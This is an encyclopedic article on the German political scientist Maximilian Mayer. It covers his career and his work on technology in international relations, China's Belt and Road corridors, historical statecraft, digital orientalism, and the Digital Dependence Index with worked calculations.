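# Maximilian Mayer: career and work on technology, China and global order

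## Training in Bochum and Bonn, and technology in international relations theory, 2002–2015

Maximilian Mayer is a German political scientist who studies how technology and infrastructure shape world politics, most often with China as the case. Since 2020 Mayer has held a junior professorship at the University of Bonn, covering international relations and the global politics of technology. The university's staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Maximilian Mayer*, lists these research interests: the role of science and technology in international relations, Chinese foreign and energy policy, and the politics of climate and environment.

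The job title joins two fields that long had little to do with each other. International Relations (IR) is the branch of political science that studies politics between states and across borders, including wars, alliances, trade and treaties. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how science, technology and society shape one another. An IR scholar studying a treaty over a shared river would probably ask what each government wanted and how strong it was, while an STS scholar would ask who measured the river, with what instruments, and whether the measurements changed what the governments thought they were bargaining over.

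Actor-network theory, a school within STS usually associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, matters a good deal for Mayer's early work. It explains events by tracing networks in which objects and organisms count as participants alongside people. In *The Global Politics of Large Dams* (2016), Joseph Lombardo of the New School for Social Research in New York cites the example of Timothy Mitchell's history of modern Egypt, where malaria-carrying mosquitoes, sugar cane and the machinery of war shape politics as much as any minister or diplomat. This claim sounds strange at first, and much of the later argument over work like Mayer's concerns how literally to take it.

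### From East Asian studies to a doctorate

Mayer came to the study of technology through the study of China. The University of Bonn's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a bachelor's programme in East Asian economy and politics at Ruhr University Bochum from 2002 to 2005, partly at Tongji University in Shanghai, and a master's programme in East Asian politics at Bochum from 2005 to 2007. Mayer worked at Bochum as a research assistant from 2003 and taught at the chair for East Asian politics from 2007 to 2009. In 2008 and 2009, Mayer also did field research in Yunnan, a province in south-west China, on climate change and social and economic change at the local level.

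Mayer worked at the Center for Global Studies at the University of Bonn from October 2009 to 2015 as lecturer, research fellow and managing assistant. The main project there was a research group on "rising knowledge powers", which asked whether Brazil, Russia, India and China were becoming producers of knowledge. Mayer and a group of students presented the work to a committee of the German parliament in May 2010, and the Bertelsmann Foundation later paid for a study that added South Africa. A lecture on the Chinese case in Freiburg in January 2013 was titled, in English translation, "From producing to inventing?".

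Mayer received the doctorate from Bonn in 2013 with the highest distinction, and the following year was a visiting scholar at the Harvard Kennedy School's Program on Science, Technology and Society. Mayer also helped to run a new section on science, technology, arts and international relations (STAIR) at the International Studies Association, a large scholarly body for IR. Mayer was the section's programme chair in 2014–2015 and its co-chair from 2015 to 2017, by which time Mayer had returned to Shanghai for a research professorship at Tongji.

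### Energy and the fear of resource wars

In 2007 Mayer and the political scientist Xuewu Gu published Mayer's first book, *Chinas Energiehunger: Mythos und Realität* ("China's thirst for energy: myth and reality"), about oil, gas and coal. Chinese demand for fuel had been climbing steeply, and commentators in Europe and the United States worried that China would end up fighting the established great powers for supplies.

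Gu and Mayer's title sets "myth" beside "reality", and Mayer's talks from these years, listed by the University of Bonn, have the same sceptical slant. A lecture in October 2007 was billed as a critical perspective on China's "energy hunger". Another, in October 2008, was on whether conflicts over resources are avoidable, with China as the example. The titles suggest the view that rising demand need not end in war. A lecture in November 2006 covered growth and energy use in China, "systemic constraints", the political response and the role of the international community. This suggests that Mayer saw demand as a result of how an economy grows, and as something governments at home and abroad could influence. They would have much less room to act if the problem were a race between states for a fixed stock of oil.

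Mayer continued to work on energy, publishing an article with Jost Wübbeke on China's international energy strategy in 2013. In 2012, Mayer and Peer Schouten had written about adapting the concept of energy security to the Anthropocene, the proposed name for an age in which human activity alters the whole planet. By then, Mayer's interest had shifted from China's aims to what IR as a discipline could take into account.

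### The dissertation: an IR without materials

Bonn accepted the dissertation on 14 March 2013 and published it on 10 March 2017. Gu supervised it, and Doris Fischer was the second examiner. In *The Unbearable Lightness of International Relations*, Mayer (2017) starts from the premise that IR textbooks leave out the fully interconnected technological world people live in. The "lightness" of the title refers to the habit of theorising world politics "as if there were no materials", or as if machines and infrastructure made no difference to theory.

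Mayer attributes the neglect of technology in international relations (IR) theory to a "Cartesian complex", rather than to chance or lack of interest. The term refers to René Descartes, who divided mind from matter. Mayer uses it for a founding commitment that makes IR a purely social science and deliberately excludes everything that is not human, along with every kind of action that mixes people and things. If he is right, adding technology to existing theories as one more variable will not help much, because the fault lies more in what the theories allow to exist (their ontology) than in how scholars gather evidence.

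The repair has two parts. The first is philosophical, and Mayer calls it "explorative realism". He asks IR scholars to stop treating time, space, knowledge, artefacts and built environments as fixed background, and to study how they come about together with politics. That means giving up the split between mind and matter, the idea that only a being with intentions can act, and the custom of sorting causes by "level of analysis", according to whether they belong to individuals, states or the international system.

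The second part is a set of working concepts, chiefly assemblage and creative destruction. An assemblage is a changing combination of people, objects and institutions that acts together without a single centre. Mayer equates assemblages with actor-networks that contain both humans and non-humans. The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the phrase "creative destruction" famous as a description of how new products and methods ruin old firms. Mayer applies it to world politics, arguing that a technological innovation alters or destabilises assemblages at every level at once. This happens through "translation", which in actor-network theory is roughly the process that draws people and things into new roles and connections. Mayer adds three classifications and three models of creative destruction so that a researcher can map how large a change is, how the size and shape of an assemblage shift, and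 where power and authority go.

The undersea telegraph illustrates this, though the example is not Mayer's own. Before it, a colonial governor months away from the capital by ship had to make many decisions alone. The cable joined governor, ministry, clerks, codebooks and relay stations in a new arrangement, and authority moved towards the ministry. It also allowed Britain, which controlled much of the network, to cut off a rival, as it did to Germany in August 1914. A theory that treats cables as one of a state's resources can account for Britain's power over Germany, but it will struggle to explain the shift in authority, because that was a change within the state itself.

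Mayer wants a "post-international and post-Cartesian version of IR", which is a lot to ask of scholars who might only want to study a particular technology, such as cables. Mayer also starts from a stronger premise than necessary, denying in the dissertation that IR has any theoretical approaches concerned with technologies, or a subfield for them. Within a year or so, Mayer was co-editing two volumes with a milder claim.

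### *The Global Politics of Science and Technology*

Mayer edited the two volumes with Mariana Carpes and Ruth Knoblich for Springer, which advertised them in 2014 as the first handbook on science and technology for IR. Carpes was then a doctoral candidate at the German Institute of Global and Area Studies, comparing the nuclear strategies of Brazil, India and South Africa. Knoblich was a research fellow and lecturer at Bochum and Bonn who worked on innovation policy and intellectual property.

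Their introduction repeats the complaint about neglect but puts it differently. The editors write that most IR theories treat science and technology as exogenous, as outside factors that the theory need not explain. Yet they find enough research on the subject to reconstruct a lively subfield that IR had not recognised as one. This seems the better description, because it suggests that the literature is scattered rather than missing, and a handbook can help with that.

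Some of the examples of technology's neglect are well chosen. *Global Transformations* (1999), a very large book on globalisation by David Held and co-authors, acknowledges near the end that new infrastructure supported the whole process. By the editors' reading, it gives the technological world less than a full page, apart from some comments on military infrastructure. In *The Clash of Civilizations*, Samuel Huntington concedes that technology mattered when he attributes Western expansion to military superiority, but he builds his argument on culture, religion and identity.

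Volume 1 groups the available approaches by where they come from. One part covers debates within IR, with contributions from Christian Bueger on experts, Joseph Pilat on the race between nuclear weapons and controls, and Chris Demchak and Peter Dombrowski on the return of borders in cyberspace. Another draws on STS, history, geography and innovation studies, with chapters by Sheila Jasanoff on seeds and biotechnology and John Krige on nuclear proliferation. A third part contains interviews, including Mayer's with Karen Litfin on taking material limits seriously and with Gabrielle Hecht on nuclear technology and the Cold War. Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, with Daniel Deudney, was the second instalment of a companion online series.

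The "toolbox" that opens volume 2 offers a second way to sort scholarship, by its assumptions about the link between technology and politics. The editors reject both the view that technology is external to social relations and the view that it dominates human behaviour or determines political outcomes. They call the positions between these extremes "techno-politics" and divide them into two broad families, interaction and co-production.

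Douglas Howland's chapter in volume 1, on the telegraph and "administrative internationalism" in the nineteenth century, provides a case for comparing interaction with co-production. In 1865 twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union to agree on tariffs and technical rules for messages that crossed borders. In the interaction account, a new machine created a practical problem and governments set up a body to solve it. In the co-production account, the network and the cooperation between states depended on each other. A single telegraph network across Europe existed only because administrators had agreed on common rules, and officials from different states had a standing reason to work together only because the network existed. The interaction account is easier to test, but co-production better explains why states kept the union going, since by then they were partly running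 their own communications through it.

### Large technical systems

Mayer next chose to study large technical systems, a unit smaller than "technology" and larger than a single machine. A large technical system is a network of machines, organisations and rules that works as a whole, such as a power grid or the internet. Historians and sociologists, including Thomas Hughes and Renate Mayntz, had pioneered the study of such systems in the 1980s. The concept is useful but unwieldy. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting call these systems "integral to modern lifestyles but arduous to analyze" and propose studying mature ones in phases.

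Michele Acuto, Mayer's co-author, has written on the international politics of garbage and later held a post at the Melbourne School of Design. Acuto has also written repeatedly about the gap between IR and technology. In *Rebalancing the encounter between science diplomacy and international relations theory*, Kaltofen and Acuto describe academic work on science in world politics as still limited. In *Technologies of International Relations*, Kaltofen, Carr and Acuto interview scholars of different generations about the place of technology in the discipline's major texts.

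Mayer and Acuto published *The Global Governance of Large Technical Systems* in the international studies journal *Millennium* in 2015.

1. Anyone can see that technology matters in global affairs, but IR still lacks systematic and critical attention to what infrastructure does in global governance, the running of common affairs without a world government.
2. Large technical systems already appear at the edges of IR's accounts. Scholars should move them to the centre.
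3. Doing so would revive the "grand questions" of the discipline.
4. It would also help scholars cope with the complexity of global governance, which other writers had recently described as a challenge to IR.

The authors offer the concept as a way past theoretical and methodological dead ends in IR and towards work with other disciplines, but they do not promise that it will solve all of the field's problems. Their argument is more modest than the dissertation's, because a scholar can accept every step without giving up the distinction between mind and matter.

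Large dams illustrate how the concept can be used. Lombardo uses Mayer and Acuto's term in a review of Christopher Sneddon's *Concrete Revolution*, a history of the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal water agency, and its projects abroad during the Cold War. In the 1940s China's Nationalist government commissioned the Bureau and its leading design engineer, John L. Savage, to study a dam in the Yangtze Gorges. The State Department objected. Its officials thought Chinese industry was too small to use the planned capacity. The cost ran to billions of dollars, and the conflict between Nationalists and Communists made completion doubtful. Allies of the Bureau replied that American firms would supply the equipment. Work began but then stopped, and construction of a dam there did not start until 1994.

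A conventional account has two actors here, the United States and China, and a dam that one might give the other. An account that treats the dam as a system also includes two American agencies with different aims, equipment makers, a river, and an economy that could not use the power. Sneddon describes a further effect in the case of the Pa Mong dam, which American planners wanted to build in Thailand in the 1960s. Sneddon argues that technical work and geopolitical purpose became so entangled that the project gained a momentum partly independent of whether it was feasible. A list of states and their interests tends to miss this effect. High costs and persistent fighting between the State Department and the Bureau's engineers still helped to end the project, and the dam was never built.

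Other scholars have since applied the idea to larger objects. Peoples and Stevens (2020) apply it to satellites in *At the outer limits of the international*. *The International Doomsday Machine*, a June 2026 conference paper, treats all the world's nuclear weapons as one large technical system rather than as separate national stockpiles, and examines what national boundaries then mean.

*Theorizing Infrastructures in Global Politics*, by Bueger (a contributor to the 2014 handbook), Liebetrau and Stockbruegger, describes a growing wave of IR studies on pipelines, ports and other large technical systems. But Bakonyi and Darwich (2024), in *Infrastructures and International Relations*, find that most IR theory still takes infrastructure as given and treats it as a passive tool. Both can be right, since case studies may accumulate for years without changing the theories that students learn first.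 If so, Mayer's 2013 diagnosis still fits IR theory but fits current research less well.

### Do systems hide the choices of states?

The nuclear paper illustrates an old worry. If the world's arsenals form one machine, it is unclear how to account for a government's decision to build another warhead. Andrew Barry, who has written on the politics of pipelines, warned in 2013 that users of actor-network theory tend to "over-expand" agency. According to Lombardo's account of this point, the expanded notion may then clash with the political actors that IR has already defined well.

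Daniel McCarthy of the University of Melbourne develops a fuller version in *Infrastructure and the integral state* (2023), writing in the tradition of the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. He makes two criticisms of Latour's theory. First, he argues that it treats the state as one actor among many, although companies, churches and parties count as independent actors only because an earlier history separated public from private. Second, he argues that it treats every connection between actors as contingent and in need of constant renewal, so it has trouble explaining why some patterns of domination last.

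McCarthy's example is US civil defence in the early Cold War. Officials wanted citizens who would not panic in a nuclear conflict, because a calm public made the threat of retaliation credible. The structure of the American state was an obstacle to compulsory training, so they worked through civil society and private partners. A researcher who follows the network will find the officials, the partners and the bombs, but needs a historical account of the state to explain why officials had to persuade citizens when they might have preferred to order them.

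McCarthy is criticizing Latour, not Mayer, and does not present the argument as decisive. It is still relevant to the dissertation, where Mayer builds on actor-networks and gives up the levels that set the state apart. The 2015 article seems less open to this criticism, because a scholar who studies a power grid can hardly avoid its owners, its regulators and decades of past decisions. McCarthy also counts work on "the global governance of large technical systems", the wording of Mayer and Acuto's title, among the studies that have shown what states materially depend on.

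The 2014 volumes offer a partial reply, since techno-politics rules out the idea that technology determines political outcomes. Bakonyi and Darwich later argue that agency belongs neither to people nor to things, but arises in the encounters between them. This answers the charge of determinism, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know which government to blame. In the case of the Yangtze dam, the doubts can be traced quite precisely to officials in the State Department. But they doubted capacity, cost and whether Chinese industry could use the power, so it would be hard to explain their objections without discussing the engineering.

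## Posts in Shanghai, Munich and Ningbo, 2015–2020

In 2015 Mayer left Bonn to become research professor at the German Studies Center of Tongji University in Shanghai, a place familiar from undergraduate study. The timing suited Mayer, who had just argued that the discipline should study large technical systems. President Xi Jinping had announced the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links across Eurasia, Africa and beyond, in 2013, and Chinese universities and think tanks were setting up centres to study it.

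At Tongji, Mayer founded and helped run an Interdisciplinary Research Lab. His University of Bonn curriculum vitae lists it as a colloquium for master's and doctoral students, first on the global politics of science and technology and a year later on "evolving frontiers" in technology and infrastructure. He also taught a master's seminar on sustainability in 2016 and 2017. His research was more scattered, and included a study of German-Chinese cooperation on energy policy, a citizen-research project called "Cities after Car", and articles with various co-authors on nuclear safety, hydropower on the Mekong and Chinese science in the Arctic.

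In 2018, Mayer moved to the Munich Center for Technology in Society, part of the Technical University of Munich, as a senior researcher. Mayer's only recorded course there is a master's module on "nudging", the practice of steering people's choices without forbidding any. Mayer had given a talk in Berlin that January on whether China's emerging social credit systems, which rate or blacklist people and firms for their conduct, amounted to "nudging with Chinese characteristics".

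Mayer was an assistant professor at the University of Nottingham Ningbo China from 2019 to 2020. His teaching there was closer to the core of the discipline, covering IR theory, Chinese government and politics, and China in international relations. Small grants funded work with Hing Kai Chan on how people share data from "intelligent devices", as well as work on the unintended consequences of infrastructure projects. Alongside his Munich and Ningbo jobs, Mayer held a research fellowship at Renmin University in Beijing from 2018 to 2020. His CV links Renmin with a 2018 project on European integration and German policy under "multiple crises". According to a University of Nottingham expert profile, he has advised the German parliament, German foundations and local government in China.

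### How infrastructure makes a Eurasian power

The main book of these years, *Rethinking the Silk Road*, grew out of a conference at Tongji in December 2015, which the university paid for. A few months before the conference, Mayer and Mikko Huotari had published a German article titled "China: geopolitics through infrastructure". By the time the book appeared, Mayer thought geopolitics was too narrow a frame. In the book's opening chapter, Mayer (2018) argues that China is rising first of all as a Eurasian power, that Eurasia itself is only now becoming a political unit, and that each process drives the other.

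The argument starts with China's domestic economy. Between 1992 and 2011, China spent an average of 8.5% of its GDP on infrastructure, compared with 4.7% in India and less than 3% in the United States and Europe. This gave state-owned builders experience and economies of scale. Then growth fell below 8% and domestic investment began to weaken, which left steel and cement makers with more capacity than they could use. State banks had money to lend. In 2015, China's Export-Import Bank lent more than $80 billion, almost three times as much as the Asian Development Bank. Railways and ports abroad would give the builders orders and link poor western provinces such as Xinjiang and Gansu to new markets.

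The resulting network gives China influence because it joins Asia and Europe into one trading space centred on China. Governments that connect to it may also adopt Chinese ways of organising an economy. The clearest example is the special economic zone, an area with its own rules on investment and trade, which China has used since the late 1970s. Mayer counts more than 50 cooperation zones tied to the planned corridors, with $18 billion already invested. In his chapter, Alexander Demissie describes African governments adopting zones and corridors for their own development goals.

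So the outcome depends on the partners, and they differ. President Vladimir Putin gave up trying to block the initiative and in June 2016 proposed a "great Eurasian partnership". Indian strategists concluded from a Chinese-funded route through Kashmir that Beijing was siding with Pakistan. Philippe Le Corre, writing on Greece and Portugal, warns that large projects can cause lasting trouble in countries with weak institutions, especially when loans go bad. Mayer infers that China can start the integration of Eurasia but cannot dictate the outcome.

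The chapter is weakest on security. Mayer writes that the initiative has no military element and that Beijing is not eager for foreign bases, yet China opened one in Djibouti in August 2017. Mayer also expects that China will eventually have to provide security along the routes or take part in local security arrangements. That forecast is better supported than the earlier claims, partly by a later chapter on Pakistan in the same book.

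### Maps, corridors and the master plan

Mayer wrote that chapter with Dániel Balázs, a research assistant at Tongji. They collected 30 maps of the Belt and Road from 2014 to 2017, 25 of them Chinese, and read them as "socio-technical imaginaries". Sheila Jasanoff, a contributor to the 2014 volumes, uses this term for shared visions of a future that science and technology are supposed to bring about. The maps run from Western Europe to China and leave out the United States. Almost all the Chinese ones leave out national borders and show lines, hubs and selected cities instead. Mayer and Balázs call the underlying logic "corridorization", by which planners organise territory along routes, so a country matters mainly for the stretch of route that crosses it.

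A map without borders is weak evidence, since railway maps also leave out most things. China's official policy document of 2015 also reaffirms the sovereignty of every participant. The China-Pakistan Economic Corridor supports the argument better, because it changed how the Pakistani state organises itself. The corridor is meant to connect western China with the port of Gwadar on the Indian Ocean, and Mayer and Balázs put the planned investment at $100 billion. Most of the money comes as loans with state guarantees, which make Pakistani taxpayers liable for company debts. Pakistan set up a force of 12,000 to protect Chinese workers, and its army took on a special role across the country.

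India also objected on territorial grounds. In January 2017 Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that connectivity "cannot override or undermine the sovereignty of other nations". Mayer and Balázs find a rival vision in Delhi, built around islands and a "blue economy" that combines growth with protection of the sea. India sends naval surveyors to chart the waters of small states, while China offers ports. In practice, though, the two visions overlap. Colombo in Sri Lanka, where Chinese companies had invested in the harbour, had become the most important gateway for India's seaborne trade.

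Mayer developed the corridor argument further with Xin Zhang, a political scientist at East China Normal University in Shanghai who works on Russia and Eurasia. In *Theorizing China-world integration*, Mayer and Zhang (2020) use maps, Chinese academic and policy writing, and observations of corridor projects to study "sociospatial reconfiguration", roughly a change in how territories, places and levels of government fit together. One form is territorial rescaling, in which a state moves tasks between levels, for example by giving a zone or corridor its own rules. They conclude that the main territorial pattern of the Belt and Road is the corridor, rather than the nation or the region.

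One example is the planned route through Bangladesh, China, India and Myanmar, which Chinese researchers quoted in the article define by its transport lines and its hubs, Kunming, Mandalay, Dhaka, Chittagong and Kolkata. Four states take part, but the discussion treats the route as a string of five cities, and India is involved mainly through West Bengal and the north-east.

Mayer and Zhang reject "expansionist and unidirectional stories" of Chinese power, in which influence flows only outwards from Beijing. Such stories leave out the local encounters and negotiations that a project needs to succeed. Pakistan's government, for example, was the first to propose the corridor. They also place China's economic statecraft within the wider reorganisation of capitalism after the 2008 financial crisis, which makes it look less distinctively Chinese.

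Other scholars see the initiative as more deliberately planned. In a commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, calls it the first modern case of explicitly linking the construction of cross-border corridors to great-power strategy. Carnegie argues that, despite its failings, the initiative is an attempt to tie much of the world economy into an order centred on China. Chen (2023), in *The Belt and Road Initiative at 10 and Corridor Connectivity*, objects that the usual Western story, in which Beijing seeks geopolitical influence and even traps countries in debt, rests on "very sketchy evidence".

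Part of this disagreement is about two separate matters, what Beijing wants and what happens locally. Local bargaining can change or defeat a plan, but that does not show that there was no plan. In his own 2018 chapter, Mayer writes that the initiative resembles a "yet-unfinished grand strategy" and limits the countermeasures open to Washington. He therefore denies only that there is a finished blueprint which other countries merely carry out, which is compatible with a good deal of strategic intent.

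### Historical statecraft

In *China's historical statecraft and the return of history*, published in *International Affairs* in November 2018, Mayer (2018) uses the term "historical statecraft" for leaders' use of stories about the past to legitimise what they do abroad. Many of the Belt and Road maps, for example, carry drawings of camels or ancient ships that recall a time when Asia was at the centre of world trade. Mayer sets the article against Francis Fukuyama's "end of history" thesis, which held that liberal democracy had no serious rival left after the Cold War.

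Mayer accepts that governments have always used history in this way, but considers the present scale unprecedented. The Chinese Communist Party uses the country's long past as a civilisation to revise its own ideology and to justify projects abroad, including the Belt and Road and the territorial claims in the South China Sea. China can then present itself as an ancient great power that is returning, and a new port as the repair of an old route. This works abroad only if foreign audiences accept the story and the worth of the cultural norms that come with it.

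For Chinese officials, the name "Silk Road" evokes centuries of peaceful exchange. Mayer reports that Indian scholars dislike it, because silk was not the main good on these routes and the name puts China at the centre of a trade that many peoples shared. An appeal to the past can give a project dignity in the eyes of one audience but put off another whose cooperation it needs.

Some writers go further and claim that Beijing wants to revive the tribute system, under which neighbouring rulers acknowledged the superior rank of the Chinese emperor. Mayer's article treats that claim as contested, and the Silk Road book dismisses a "neo-tributary" reading as detached from the complicated reality of Eurasian politics.

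Later research supports the concept of historical statecraft but casts doubt on how well the practice works. In *From positive to negative historical statecraft*, Smith and Fallon (2024) analysed twenty years of regular press conferences at China's foreign ministry. Smith had written with Mayer in 2019 on Brexit and "the trap of history". Smith and Fallon conclude that China's appeals to past grandeur and philosophy largely failed to inspire international audiences, and that darker episodes crept into the ministry's language during Xi's second term. Press conferences are, however, much weaker evidence of what foreigners believed than of what officials said. An article in The Diplomat (2024) finds that nationalist history clashes with the message China had been sending abroad that its rise would be peaceful and harmonious. If both are right, historical statecraft describes Beijing's conduct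 well but explains rather little of its influence.

### Digital orientalism

The chapter "China's Authoritarian Internet and Digital Orientalism" appeared in 2020 in a volume edited by Denise Feldner. "Digital orientalism" adapts a term from the literary scholar Edward Said, who used "orientalism" to mean the Western habit of inventing an inferior East to feel superior to it. Applied to the internet, the criticism is that Western observers portray China's digital life as an exotic opposite of their own.

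Mahoney (2022), in *China's Rise as an Advanced Technological Society*, credits Mayer with introducing the term and builds his own theory on it. Mahoney argues that until about 2017 Western observers saw China as backward but on its way to becoming a liberal democracy. They then came to see it as a technological power on a different path, and a general fear of technology merged with fear of China. He thinks they miss how much China and the West share, since digital technology has changed government and social life in both. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay on the social credit system, considers whether the system is inherently Chinese or the dark side of a common urge to monitor and standardise people, and similarly argues against treating it in isolation.

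Critics can reply that such comparisons understate state control, because an American company may gather as much data about its users but cannot detain them. The journalist Josh Chin told the China Media Project that surveillance in Xinjiang was so extreme that it was hard to imagine on a broad scale until the pandemic. Health codes then tracked people's movements across China and rated their risk of infection, much as the systems in Xinjiang had purported to track Uyghurs' exposure to radical Islam. Chin also calls WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, a very effective tool of social control. Imbach, in *Locating Digital China*, describes the "Great Firewall" as shorthand for the ever-expanding institutional, technical and ideological apparatus with which the state monitors online life.

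Mayer accepts part of this in his title, which calls China's internet authoritarian. He had also lectured on the Great Firewall, describing it as a form of "documentation power" in 2014 and as an "infrastructure of disconnection" in January 2018. The dispute is therefore less about whether control exists than about how much emphasis it should get. In *The Digital Dilemma*, Stockmann and Luo (2025) start from the same difficulty. They see two tales about the Chinese internet, one of state control and one of innovation and rapid growth, that need to be explained together.

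Mahoney saw China's response to COVID-19 as a clear example of a technological society that had overtaken the United States, while Chin thought the health codes showed that methods from Xinjiang could reach everyone. Mahoney's article appeared in June 2022, six months before Beijing dropped most of its COVID controls after street protests.

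## Return to Bonn and the measurement of digital dependence, 2020–2026

Mayer returned to Bonn from Ningbo in 2020 to take up a junior professorship, a fixed-term German post for scholars seeking a full professorship. The university still listed him as a junior professor in its press release of 30 March 2026, *Pinpointing Europe's Digital Dependencies*. He works at the Center for Advanced Security, Strategic and Integration Studies (CASSIS), the university's research centre for foreign, European and security policy. In early 2021 he was also one of the academics who proposed "No-Covid", a plan to bring infections in Germany close to zero and then reopen the country region by region.

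### China's modernity and data power

From 2020 to 2025, Mayer led a research group funded by the science ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Bonn. According to CASSIS's *Infrastructures of China's Modernity and Their Global Constitutive Effects*, the group started from the hypothesis that China has caught up with the industrialised societies, and perhaps passed them. On this view, China has produced its own version of modernity, which both shapes other countries and attracts them. The "constitutive effects" in the title are changes in the basic structure of political and economic order elsewhere, such as how a government divides up its territory, and don't include individual gains such as a trade deal won by Beijing.

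The group compared four types of infrastructure: logistics, data, manipulation and memory. The logistics project continued Mayer's earlier work on corridors. According to CASSIS in *Infrastructures of Logistics*, one of the project's questions is whether other states adopt Chinese ways of organising territory and regulation. The results appeared in separate publications. Mayer edited the *Routledge Handbook on Global China* with Emilian Kavalski, Xin Zhang and Marina Rudyak, and *The Digitalization of Memory Practices in China* (2025) with Frederik Schmitz.

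The group's hypothesis is hard to test as a whole. An African government that sets up a special economic zone may be copying China or following an older model, such as the zone Ireland opened at Shannon in 1959.

The University of Bonn lists three articles on data from 2022 and 2023 that Mayer wrote with Ying Huang. They cover digital currencies, China's "selective connectivity" in cyberspace (also with Nicolas Huppenbauer) and China's data power. The title of the third, which begins "China's Global Data Power", includes "datafication", the conversion of more and more of life, from payments to friendships, into data that can be stored and analysed. Data power is, broadly, the influence that comes from controlling such data and the systems that collect them. China clearly has a great deal of it at home, but its reach abroad depends partly on whose platforms people in other countries use, which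 Mayer was measuring in a parallel project.

### How the index works

Mayer and Yen-Chi Lu published the Digital Dependence Index (DDI) in 2022. The same state ministry funded it, together with the Shanghai office of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Christian Democrats. By then, European politicians were often talking about "digital sovereignty". CASSIS presented the index in a notice, *Measurement of Digital Dependence* (2022), as a way to judge whether policy in Brussels and Berlin was "more than merely symbolic".

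The methods paper, CASSIS's *Digital Dependence Index* (2022), defines digital dependence as how much people and organisations in a country have to rely on foreign-controlled technology for their digital activities. The index covers 23 countries: the G20 states plus Estonia, Israel, Kenya and Singapore. Scores combine data on trade, infrastructure and patents, and run from 0, where a country uses no foreign digital technology, to 1, where it uses only foreign technology.

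The trade data come from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and cover goods and services in information and communication technology (ICT). Mayer and Lu divide a country's imports by its imports plus exports. Ideally the score would be the foreign share of everything the country buys, but they had no figures for total domestic demand. Germany imported $103.7 billion of ICT goods in 2019 and exported $73.2 billion, which gives a score of 0.59.

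"Infrastructure" here means the products through which people get online: browsers, search engines, social media, smartphones, tablets, and operating systems for computers and phones. The score for each is the market share of foreign firms. Google and Bing together had 3% of Chinese searches in 2018, so China scored 0.03 for search engines. The web analytics company Statcounter estimates these shares from page views on more than two million sites.

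A country's patent score is the share of the world's ICT patent grants in a given year that went to applicants from other countries, averaged over seven fields such as semiconductors and computer technology. Counting foreign patents inside each country would be more direct, but because firms file where the big markets are, it would make the United States and Japan look dependent and countries with few filings look independent. The global count, however, favours large countries, so a small country will score close to 1 however inventive its firms are.

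The published formula groups these data into hardware, software and intellectual property. Hardware and software each consist half of trade and half of infrastructure, so the standard version comes to the same thing as

DDI = 0.33 × T + 0.33 × I + 0.33 × P

where T is the average trade score, I the average infrastructure score and P the patent score. (The weights add up to 0.99, so no country can quite reach 1.) Mayer and Lu also calculate three lopsided versions. The trade-centred one works out at 0.72 for trade, 0.18 for infrastructure and 0.10 for patents, and the infrastructure-centred one swaps the first two weights. The third gives patents 0.80.

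South Korea in 2019 makes a good worked example. Its applicants received 7,573 of 50,907 patents in audio-visual technology, which gives 0.85 for that field, and the average over all seven fields is 0.87. The results paper, Mayer and Lu's *Digital Autonomy?* (2022), gives South Korea 0.51 on the trade-centred version and 0.68 on the infrastructure-centred one. That is enough to recover the two missing scores:

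0.72 × T + 0.18 × I + 0.10 × 0.87 = 0.51

0.18 × T + 0.72 × I + 0.10 × 0.87 = 0.68

The solution is T = 0.41 and I = 0.72, and the overall score is 0.33 × (0.41 + 0.72 + 0.87) = 0.66, as published. South Korea does well on trade because it exports a lot of electronics. Its patent score, even at 0.87, is one of the lowest of the 23.

Mayer and Lu sort the scores into four levels, using terms from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. A country is sensitive if an outside shock hurts it before it can change its policies, and vulnerable if the shock still hurts after it has changed them. Scores up to 0.25 count as low sensitivity, 0.25 to 0.5 as high sensitivity, 0.5 to 0.75 as low vulnerability, and above 0.75 as high vulnerability.

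These names suggest more than a market share can measure. Whether a shock still hurts a country after it changes policy depends on how quickly it can find or build a substitute, and the index has no data on that. The index also gives no extra weight to critical technologies. The methods paper acknowledges this, noting that chip makers cannot work without specialised design software, whereas most economies could lose many of the apps in Google's store without serious damage.

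The gaps in the data matter less. Canada had no figure for trade in services in 2019, so Mayer and Lu used its average for 2005–2018. Saudi Arabia and South Africa had none for any year, so both received the average of the other 21 countries, 0.45. Since services trade makes up a sixth of the standard score, an error of 0.2 there would move the total by about 0.03. Blank patent entries count as zero, which is reasonable for countries that file very few. Statcounter's data gave Facebook 51% of Chinese social media in 2017, although Beijing had blocked it since 2009, so Mayer and Lu manually set China's dependence on foreign social media to zero.

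### What the scores show

Twenty of the 23 countries were highly vulnerable in 2019. The exceptions were the United States at 0.47, China at 0.58 and South Korea at 0.66. Germany scored 0.82 and France 0.84. The average barely changed, from 0.82 in 2010 to 0.80 in 2019. But the United States improved by 7 points and China by 12, and Germany, France and Britain each fell 6 points further behind the United States.

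The gap is widest in infrastructure, where the United States scored 0.07, China 0.58, and Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Estonia 0.98 each. Patent shares changed the most. Chinese applicants received 24% of the world's ICT patents in 2019, up from almost none in 2000, while Japan's share fell by 18 points. Mayer and Lu note that some of the Chinese patents may be of lower quality.

The paper also scores dependence on individual partners. By this measure, Europe depends on China for goods and on the United States for platforms and devices.

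| 2019 | ICT goods trade: on China | ICT goods trade: on the US | Infrastructure: on China | Infrastructure: on the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| France | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Britain | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Italy | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Estonia | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

The infrastructure columns are more convincing than the trade columns, and they suggest that China had very little data power in Europe in 2019. The trade scores can mislead because, for any two countries, they add up to 1 by construction. Estonia scores 0.06 on the United States, so the United States scores 0.94 on Estonia. Under the index's thresholds, this makes the United States highly vulnerable to Estonia, which sold only $1.3 billion of ICT goods to the entire world that year.

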